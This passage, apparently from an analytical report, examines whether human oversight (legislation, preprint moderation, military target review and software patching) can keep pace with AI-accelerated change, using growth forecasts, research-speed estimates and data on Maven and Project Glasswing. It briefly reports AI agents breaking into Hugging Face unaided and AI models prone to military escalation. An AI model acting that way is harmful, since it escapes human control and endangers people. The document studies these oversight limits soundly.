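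Growth could become fast later even if adoption is slow now. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, automating the last few removes the remaining bottlenecks and brings most of the gain. Erdil and Besiroglu show that even a constant rate of automation can produce slow growth for many years and then very fast growth as automation nears completion. Legislators who based their timetable on the early years would be unprepared for this acceleration.

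### Current figures and expert forecasts

The US economy grew by 2.4 percent in 2025, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). That is well below the growth rate at the start of Jones and Tonetti's fast case, even though their rate is for income per person and so excludes population growth.

Jobs data show possible early effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews a US study that found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall but no link to whether employers had adopted AI. Karger and colleagues conclude that any effect across the whole economy is still hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. Predictions for productivity vary widely. One estimate is that AI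 will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, or output relative to all the labour and capital used. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to growth in output per unit of labour over a decade in the most exposed countries.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with strong accuracy records, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent annual US growth, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0 percent over the medium run and 1.7 percent over the long run. Most economists surveyed predicted no major break from recent trends, citing past growth rates, slow adoption, demographic pressures, policy responses and possible infrastructure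 shortages.

On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by then, at no greater cost. Even in that scenario, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050, though they were less certain about it and their forecasts varied more widely.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. New AI models may therefore do little to settle the dispute until they affect economic output. The survey closed before the release of systems such as GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether experts changed their views in 2026.

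Some estimates fall between these forecasts and explosive growth. RAND, a policy research organisation, compared AI that only assists people with AI that can fully replace them. AI that can fully replace people added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, with a median of 2.6. RAND treats this as an upper bound because the estimate assumes that developers make advanced AI safe and deploy it successfully.

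### Growth during one oversight cycle

Multiplying these rates by the length of an oversight cycle gives a rough estimate of how much output, used here as a proxy for conditions, changes per cycle. For cycle lengths, the table uses the roughly six weeks OpenAI took from diagnosing the July 2026 intrusion to releasing GPT-6 Astra, a two-year legislative process, and the 40 months from when the EU's AI Act was proposed to when it entered into force.

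| Annual growth | Doubling time | Growth in 6 weeks | Growth in 2 years | Growth in 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 0.3% | 6% | 10% |
| 4% | 18 years | 0.5% | 8% | 14% |
| 13% | 5.7 years | 1.4% | 28% | 50% |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 3.1% | 69% | 140% |
| 100% | 1 year | 8.3% | 300% | 908% |

If the economy grew by 4 percent a year, slightly above the economists' forecast for rapid AI progress, it would change little more during a two-year legislative process than it does today. At 30 percent a year, it would grow by 69 percent in those two years. Legislators would have to finish in about 12 weeks to keep growth during the process to the present 6 percent. If output doubled every year, they would have about a month.

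If a developer took six weeks to correct an AI system while the economy grew at 30 percent a year, the economy would expand in that time by about as much as it now does in a year. Explosive growth would therefore strain legislation, which is slower, long before it strained developers' own corrections, at least if economic output tracked changes in the conditions under which AI systems operate.

### Why output is a poor measure of unfamiliarity

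Economic output is easy to compare across scenarios, and Christiano counts its doublings to test whether AI progress is gradual. But output is the total value of goods and services, whether or not they are new, so it can grow a lot while the world stays familiar. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology. A medical AI would then see many more patients, but people could already have tested it on the same illnesses and treatments.

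Conditions can also change greatly without growth. Traffic fell by up to half in early 2020 while output was shrinking. A war can close borders, fill hospitals and redirect factories within weeks. A new kind of institution, such as a company run entirely by AI, might add almost nothing to output at first while raising questions that no court has considered. Infinite software would transform the work of banks, hospitals and armies, but in Jones and Tonetti's calculation it raises output by only about 2 percent, which is less than an ordinary year's growth.

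Official statistics miss some changes altogether. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, when search engines and Wikipedia were changing how people found information. Growth figures also don't show who gains. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, wages collapse despite 18 percent growth, and laws based on the assumption that most people live on their earnings would be out of date.

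The weak links that slow growth may not limit harm. Jones points out that a production chain needs every link to work, but an attacker has to break only one. Someone could misuse an AI that was superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even while most of the economy still depended on human labour. If growth were slow, legislators would have time to rewrite tax and employment law, but not necessarily to prepare for such an attack.

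## How fast science and AI research could change

A new invention can make the world unfamiliar before it adds anything to economic output, so the pace of research may matter more for oversight than the pace of economic growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that, unless people agree to slow it down, AI will probably bring as much technological progress in less than a decade as the past hundred years did.

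### A century of progress in a decade

The argument depends on how quickly AI could add to the world's research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's contribution by the number of human researchers who could do the same work remotely. Two trends increase it:

- Running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text). Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04.
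- The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year.

Together, these trends would multiply AI research effort by about 25 each year, a growth rate of 2,400 percent. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, so AI effort would grow about 600 times as fast. This faster growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the work, but that share can rise abruptly. Suppose people contribute 100 units of effort and AI contributes 1. The total would rise from 101 to 129 after one year and to 733 after two.

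Progress grows more slowly than effort, because ideas become harder to find and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold in that time, nearly doubling every year.

They think AI research effort will probably match human effort within two decades, and they consider two cases for the ten years after that.

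| Yearly growth | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over the decade | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The aggressive case assumes a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software and those improvements make further ones easier to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this loop roughly even odds. The conservative case leaves out the loop but still has more than three centuries of progress in the decade, if research requires only thought.

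Because research also needs equipment, experiments and waiting, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth in AI effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a large margin. But their conclusion depends on the size of this allowance, which is a judgement. If experiments are weak links like those Jones and Tonetti describe in the economy, extra thinking soon stops helping. With their preferred σ of 0.3, their formula implies that unlimited thinking would raise research output by only 35 percent if thinking were half the work, and multiply it by 2.7 if thinking were nine-tenths.

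MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that thought can replace some experiments and improve the rest. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, run simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most informative experiments. In effect, they claim that σ is higher in research than in the wider economy, which is plausible for some fields and doubtful for others. They expect research to speed up most in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and least in high-energy physics and drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments.

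Slow fields would lower the average rate of progress without stopping the fast ones. Reviewers have more reason to watch the fast fields than the average, because a single new technology may put AI systems in conditions where people haven't tested them.

### Which human processes are fixed

If every process in society sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. The more likely case, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, is that technology speeds up but people do not. For human decision-making, a tenfold speedup of this kind is like keeping technology at its present speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A tenfold rise in the drift rate produces as much change per oversight cycle as making the cycle ten times longer.

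One example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over thirteen days. If events had moved ten times faster, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk a submarine captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have made a very different and much riskier decision.

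The example treats all thirteen days as time that nobody could shorten, but people spent some of them waiting for messages. Written messages between the two governments took hours to send, decode and translate, and after the crisis the governments set up a direct line. Oversight likewise includes steps of several kinds:

- **Biological limits.** People need sleep, can read only so fast, and take time to persuade each other. A patient's body takes time to respond to a drug.
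- **Limits set by rules.** Elections, consultation periods and conference deadlines follow a calendar. People can change the calendar, though often only through another slow process.
- **Removable delays.** Computers can speed up searching, calculating, drafting and translating, and an organisation can divide some of the reading among more people.

Suppose a review takes ten days, of which people spend two reading and discussing and eight waiting for analyses. If AI makes the analyses ten times faster, the review takes 2.8 days. If the world also changes ten times as fast, it changes 2.8 times as much during each review as it did before, instead of ten times as much. To keep that amount from rising at all, people would have to do their two days of reading and discussion in a fifth of a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could help a great deal, but they expect human thought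 and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck.

### The load on scientific review

Scientific publishing shows what can happen when production speeds up but checking does not. Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators decide whether each one is suitable. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the number of submissions in three Septembers.

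| Month | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris says that before AI, there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, so moderators could restrict the few people who went far beyond it. AI has made that limit uncertain. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has therefore accepted at most two papers per submitter per calendar month. It calls the rule a stopgap while it works out new norms and improves its tools.

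Rejected papers count towards arXiv's cap on submissions because they also take up moderators' time, according to The Insider (2026). Submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time with poor papers. IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) reports that this has delayed good papers by days to weeks.

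SocArXiv, a smaller server that hosts social science papers, went further and stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give the server time to write a policy.

Delays of this kind can grow even if reviewers don't slow down. Suppose reviewers can check 100 papers a month. If 110 arrive each month, the backlog reaches 120 after a year, and a new paper waits just over a month. If 200 arrive each month, the backlog reaches 1,200 and the wait is a year. Faster production can therefore lengthen the cycle, so the two rates in the formula for change per cycle are not independent.

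Submission counts measure the load on reviewers but not the speed of science, because many of the extra papers are thin and some authors split one study into several. Theoretical computer science has a harder problem, because AI-generated papers there may contain important results. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, says AI has made it much easier to solve significant open problems without understanding them.

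STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. At 1,600, there would be about 16 submissions for each of the 99 programme committee members, compared with about 8 at the earlier volume. Submissions are due on 2 November and STOC promised decisions by 1 February, which gives the committee 13 weeks. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also rose, from 20,000 to 60,000 in one year.

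STOC limits each author to five papers, publishes all submissions under their authors' names, and lets authors and reviewers use AI. It also requires a video in which an author explains the work. The *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes, with the author visible, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The video tests whether a person understands the result, but it adds to the material to review. Watching 1,600 videos would take at least 533 hours, though reviewers don't have to watch them.

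One institution's remedy can also add to another's workload. STOC requires authors to submit to arXiv, before the deadline, every paper they submit to the conference. Under arXiv's cap, someone with five papers would have to spread them over three calendar months, unless co-authors uploaded some.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics can avoid part of the bottleneck in human review. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. If each step follows from the rules, the theorem holds as stated, and no referee has to check the argument line by line.

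Software can check a formal proof at machine speed, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, because the software will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof themselves. Understanding the result takes longer, because a check in a program such as Lean doesn't show people why the theorem is true, whether the same idea would solve other problems, or which research plans relied on a different answer. An engineer who only needs to know that the theorem is true can use it immediately, but people who need to judge its consequences have to wait until someone understands it.

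Few other fields can copy this arrangement. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from assumptions about a drug, but only observations of patients can show whether those assumptions are true.

### Measuring the speed of AI research

AI research matters most to this comparison because faster research changes the systems that people are trying to oversee. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it.

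The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) that AI wrote more than 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September, so about 88 percent still needed human input. People reviewed every change before release and remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training.

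Google also tracked its models' capability with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, 30 percent faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be chance, or a real speed-up that can't be confirmed with only a few months of data. If it is real, Google now makes what was a year's progress at the earlier rate in about nine months. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power. The assessment also drew on a survey of 12 senior staff.

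In an interview published on 30 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed faster model development and better performance to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop their successors (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Google would keep people overseeing the process because of concerns about losing control.

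Both accounts could be accurate. Google released more models after the October report, and AI may have begun to help more. Its help may also be too small to stand out from the trend. But neither article gives a figure for the speed-up, and Kavukcuoglu has a commercial interest in saying that Google's models are improving quickly. The October report is therefore the better evidence for the period it covers, but it doesn't settle what happened in the autumn.

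Some of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement is over what the term means. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* quotes Google's chief executive as saying in October that the company is "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement. But Pichai also described loops in which agents help researchers with parts of model development. Most of the researchers interviewed for a Gladstone AI report that month, including some from Anthropic and DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement to emerge within three to twelve months.

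Anthropic published its own figures in June 2026, in *When AI Builds Itself*. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's production systems in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI had increased their output about fourfold. Anthropic cautioned that these figures probably overstate the gain.

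It also had AI agents work on the open problem of whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving it in more than 800 hours of combined work. If the researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents spent about ten times as many hours. But agents can work in parallel at any time of day, so the extra hours need not mean a longer wait. People chose the problem, which is an important part of research.

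Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes two sceptics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, thinks the increase in AI-written code shows that the technology is useful, not that it has made a great leap. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accuses AI companies of joining a "hype train". The article notes that Anthropic published its account days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. The timing is a reason to want independent measurements, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's figures are wrong.

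### Why more AI-written code need not mean faster progress

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of speed. Suppose engineers used to write 100 lines a day, and AI now writes 75 percent of the code. Total output has quadrupled if the engineers still write 100 lines and AI adds 300, but it hasn't changed if they write 25 and AI writes the other 75. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in April 2026. Yet the company's capability index stayed close to its earlier trend. By October, Hindustan Times was quoting Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, as calling the figure "meaningless" because AI now influences all the code that Google touches.

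Writing code is also only part of the work. O'Reilly's *The Other 80%* puts it at about 20 percent of a software developer's job and applies Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If coding takes up 20 percent of the job, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.25 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to accelerate at least 90 percent of the work. The 20 percent estimate is rough and applies to software development in general, and AI now helps with other parts of the job too, so the real gain could be larger.

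Checking takes up some of the remaining time. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour run in which the model looked for ways to speed up a large program. After review, Google's engineers released two of its optimisations and rejected four. The two released optimisations were valuable, and one cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40 percent. But counting everything the model proposed would have given three times the number of improvements that people accepted.

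People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. According to Al-Sibai in *What Actually Happens When Programmers Use AI Is Hilarious*, 16 programmers in a 2025 trial by METR took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they used AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. With AI, they spent less time coding but more time reviewing its work, writing prompts and waiting. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed in 2026. The mistaken estimates are still a reason to be cautious about staff surveys, including Google's and Anthropic's.

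New code for an experiment is of little use until there are chips to run it on. In Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Pichai says the computing power Google has today depends on decisions made in 2024, and that the whole industry is short of it. An AI system that writes experiments ten times as fast may therefore lengthen the queue for the same chips.

But a steady trend in the index doesn't prove that AI contributes little. MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that discoveries get harder to find applies to AI research too, so AI may be doing more of the work each year just to maintain the usual rate of progress, which would fall without it.

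*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes two views of AI's growing role in research. Some observers expect full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The share of code written by AI is consistent with both views. The time from a research idea to a measured improvement and the proportion of projects that need no human decision would be more informative.

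### Where production or checking is the limit

The table gives the step that seems to limit each field in late 2026. The entries are judgements, and better tools could change them.

| Field | Limiting step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-energy physics | Producing results | Experiments need large machines and long periods of data collection |
| Drug development | Checking results | AI can propose drugs quickly, but trials have to follow patients over time |
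| Mathematics with formal proofs | Producing results, then understanding them | Software checks the proof, but people still have to work out what it means |
| Theoretical computer science without formal proofs | Checking results | Papers arrive faster than experts can read them |
| Routine software | Checking results | AI writes code quickly, but people still review it |
| AI research | Producing results | Experiments compete for computing power, and people choose the research directions |

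The entry for AI research describes what limits progress towards more capable models. Slow safety checks limit that progress less, because they seldom delay a release. STOC likewise publishes submissions before reviewing them, so researchers can build on a paper during the 13 weeks before the committee decides whether to accept it.

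## How fast military and cyber operations could change

Slow review is hardest to sustain in a conflict, because an opponent gains from the delay. Alex Karp heads Palantir, the main contractor for the US military's targeting software. He says a system that cuts the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete (Al-Monitor, 2026). Karp has a commercial interest in this claim, but a commander who agrees with him will see every extra check as a danger to friendly troops.

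Opponents also change conditions on purpose. An army that learns how enemy software recognises trucks can disguise its trucks or set out decoys. Mazzetto and Upfal's limit on learning under drift describes a worst case that ordinary change may never produce, but an opponent has good reason to try to create it. Strikes are irreversible, so correcting the software after a mistaken one protects only people near later targets.

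### From detection to strike

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system processes a target, based on official demonstrations and Palantir's own documents.

1. **Collection.** Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed it from 179 sources.
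2. **Detection.** Image-recognition models mark possible targets, which appear in a yellow box on the user's screen.
3. **Validation.** An analyst accepts or rejects the label.
4. **Choice of weapon.** The software ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. **Approval.** A person orders the strike from the same screen.
6. **Assessment.** Users watch the effects through live video and other sensors.

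Targeting staff used to work on eight or nine separate systems and move information between them by hand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the best-known targeting cell of the Iraq war. It needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell.

For the same output, each target therefore received about a hundredth of the staff time. Much of the saving may have come from clerical work. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the programme behind Maven, recalls that people once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software took over all the gathering and none of the analysis, staff time would fall to 3 percent of its old level. A fall to 1 percent implies that people also spent about two-thirds less time on analysis. Both figures are rough, and the two cells may have had different duties,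 but the figures suggest that Maven replaced some human judgement as well as clerical work.

Human review had large gaps even before AI. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone watching the footage. In 2022, the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images.

### How long people spend on each target

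Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. If 20 people each worked an eight-hour shift and divided 5,000 targets among themselves, they would have about two minutes per target. Spending ten minutes on each target would take more than 100 people. Real operations may have more staff and fewer targets than this.

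Manson describes an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why the software had chosen them. The US military replies that commanders always make the final decision, and CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. But commanders can make the final decision without having time to check the evidence behind it.

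That evidence was often wrong in the past. According to Tech Brew, US military tests found that as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 84 percent for human analysts. The software has improved since then, but at that accuracy a reviewer who accepted every label in a batch of 1,000 would have let about 400 errors through.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first large test. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as CSIS says were possible before Maven. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the two countries hit more targets a day than in any of their campaigns in recent decades, and about twice as many as Israel hit at the start of its bombardment of Gaza.

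These figures measure how fast US forces struck targets, not how fast anyone approved them. The forces started with an existing list, which staff may have had weeks to check. Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* finds that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The original list had probably run out too, and staff needed time to identify new targets, confirm them and plan each attack. Vision of Humanity cites a US military count of more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, an average of about 320 a day. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed.

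Israel's use of AI in Gaza has produced the most disputed figures. According to Tech Brew, a former Israeli chief of staff said that one system could generate about 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year. That is roughly a 730-fold increase. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds approving each person marked by another system, Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to check each target independently. The two accounts conflict mainly over whether people followed the army's rules.

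Faster targeting has not clearly made strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose after the US introduced Maven in Somalia, and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm during this early use. Other changes in the campaign could explain the rise. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) describes the bombing of a primary school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, which killed more than 170 people, most of them students. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish whether Maven played any part in choosing the target.

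Replacing a model in a military system takes far longer than approving a target. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language abilities until the company and the Pentagon fell out in 2026, and President Trump then gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, explained that the department had relied on one supplier and could not easily connect other models to its classified networks. If Claude had developed a dangerous fault, commanders could have switched it off, but replacing it would have taken just as long. At 300 targets a day, a six-month delay would span about 54,000 targets.

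### Escalation before leaders can respond

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated forces start or escalate before leaders can stop it. The term comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down by about 9 percent, and most of the loss reversed within about half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped end the fall. Two automated forces could likewise each treat the other's response as a new attack, but no outside body could pause them both.

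For example, suppose each side's systems respond to the other's moves in ten seconds, and leaders need ten minutes to learn what is happening and agree on an order. The systems would make 60 moves before the order arrived. If a person spent two minutes approving each move, they would make only five. Leaders would have even less time to think than in the Cuban missile crisis compressed tenfold.

No war is known to have started this way, so the evidence is indirect. According to GZERO Media, the US military knows that AI models are prone to escalation and does not yet have an adequate fix. Armed forces also have a strong reason to let weapons act alone. War on the Rocks notes that the United States is preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons more useful. But commanders can't order a weapon to stop once they have lost contact with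 it.

The Iran campaign is evidence against AI outrunning human review in war, because aircraft, crews and stocks of prepared targets set its pace after the first days, and people still ordered the strikes. A flash war would need weapons that were already in range and authorised to fire without human approval. Missile defences, drone swarms and cyber operations come closer to meeting these conditions than bombing campaigns do. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 averaged about 160 actions an hour without anyone directing them.

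### What the rules on human judgement require

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The department also requires realistic evidence that a weapon works, and the people who authorise, direct or operate it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

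The directive does not define "appropriate" as a number of minutes or limit how many targets one person may approve. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguous wording from 2012. Two minutes of review might satisfy the rule for a warship at sea but not for a building in a city, and the commander usually has to decide whether it does.

War on the Rocks points out that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. It argues that the phrase human "in the loop" wrongly implies continuous supervision, which even many conventional weapons lack. On its reading, the judgement that matters is the decision to authorise force, which comes before the weapon is deployed.

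Just Security described an update to the directive as pending in 2026, and urged the department to use it to tighten definitions, because officials and critics still mean different things by "autonomous weapons". Maven further complicates the definition because a person orders each strike, so it does not fit the usual picture of an autonomous weapon, even if that person has little time to check.

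Anthropic's contract had included a stricter limit, which barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The company's refusal to drop this limit and another on mass domestic surveillance caused the dispute with the Pentagon. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply their technology for classified networks.

### Finding software flaws and repairing them

In cyber operations, review mostly means finding and repairing software flaws before an attacker uses them. An attacker has to find a flaw and develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and get users to install it.

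Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, to search their own software for flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, and that several were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before.

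It is less clear how much of this increase came from the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use and earlier models might have found as many flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program. But Epoch AI also found that it raised fewer false alarms, which saves reviewers time.

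Repairs have not kept up with either kind of progress. Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. By May, people had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws that Mythos Preview rated serious. Of those, about 91 percent were real and 62 percent were also serious. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

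Several sources give later counts. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared Anthropic's public ledger with its dashboard in September, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) repeated the count in November. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives the partners' total in October, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds the number of patches.

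| Date (2026) | What the count covers | Flaws | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| September | All of Anthropic's open-source findings | 26,153 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard | 0.8% or 1.6% |
| October | Verified flaws from 33 partners and Anthropic | Over 135,000 | Over 9,300 patches | About 7% |
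| November | All of Anthropic's open-source findings | 37,966 | 217 in the ledger | 0.6% |

The lowest percentages exaggerate the gap because they include unconfirmed findings. Anthropic had verified only about 5,500 open-source flaws by October, and 217 fixes would be about 4 percent of those. The ledger probably misses some fixes too, and VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells information about software flaws. Even so, between September and November Anthropic's total rose by nearly 12,000 findings while the ledger recorded only 15 more fixes, or about one for every 800 new findings.

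Most findings are delayed before a maintainer can start work. In September, only about a tenth had reached the ledger, because Anthropic wanted people to check them first. Checking is necessary, since Claude rated 91.5 percent of one group of flaws as serious and the maintainers agreed on only 51.3 percent. Maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw is a poor guide to how long the whole process takes, because it leaves out the wait for checking and presumably excludes flaws that nobody has patched yet.

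Companies that repair their own code do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with help from Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model. They could change the code themselves instead of having to persuade a volunteer.

Attackers do not exploit every unrepaired flaw. VulnCheck linked 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* summarises a UK government review of 337 incidents, in which most successful attacks used familiar weaknesses. Even groups linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had a patch. Writing patches faster would not have stopped those attacks unless organisations had also installed them faster.

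### How fast attackers could improve

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly raised its estimate of how fast AI is improving at hacking. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

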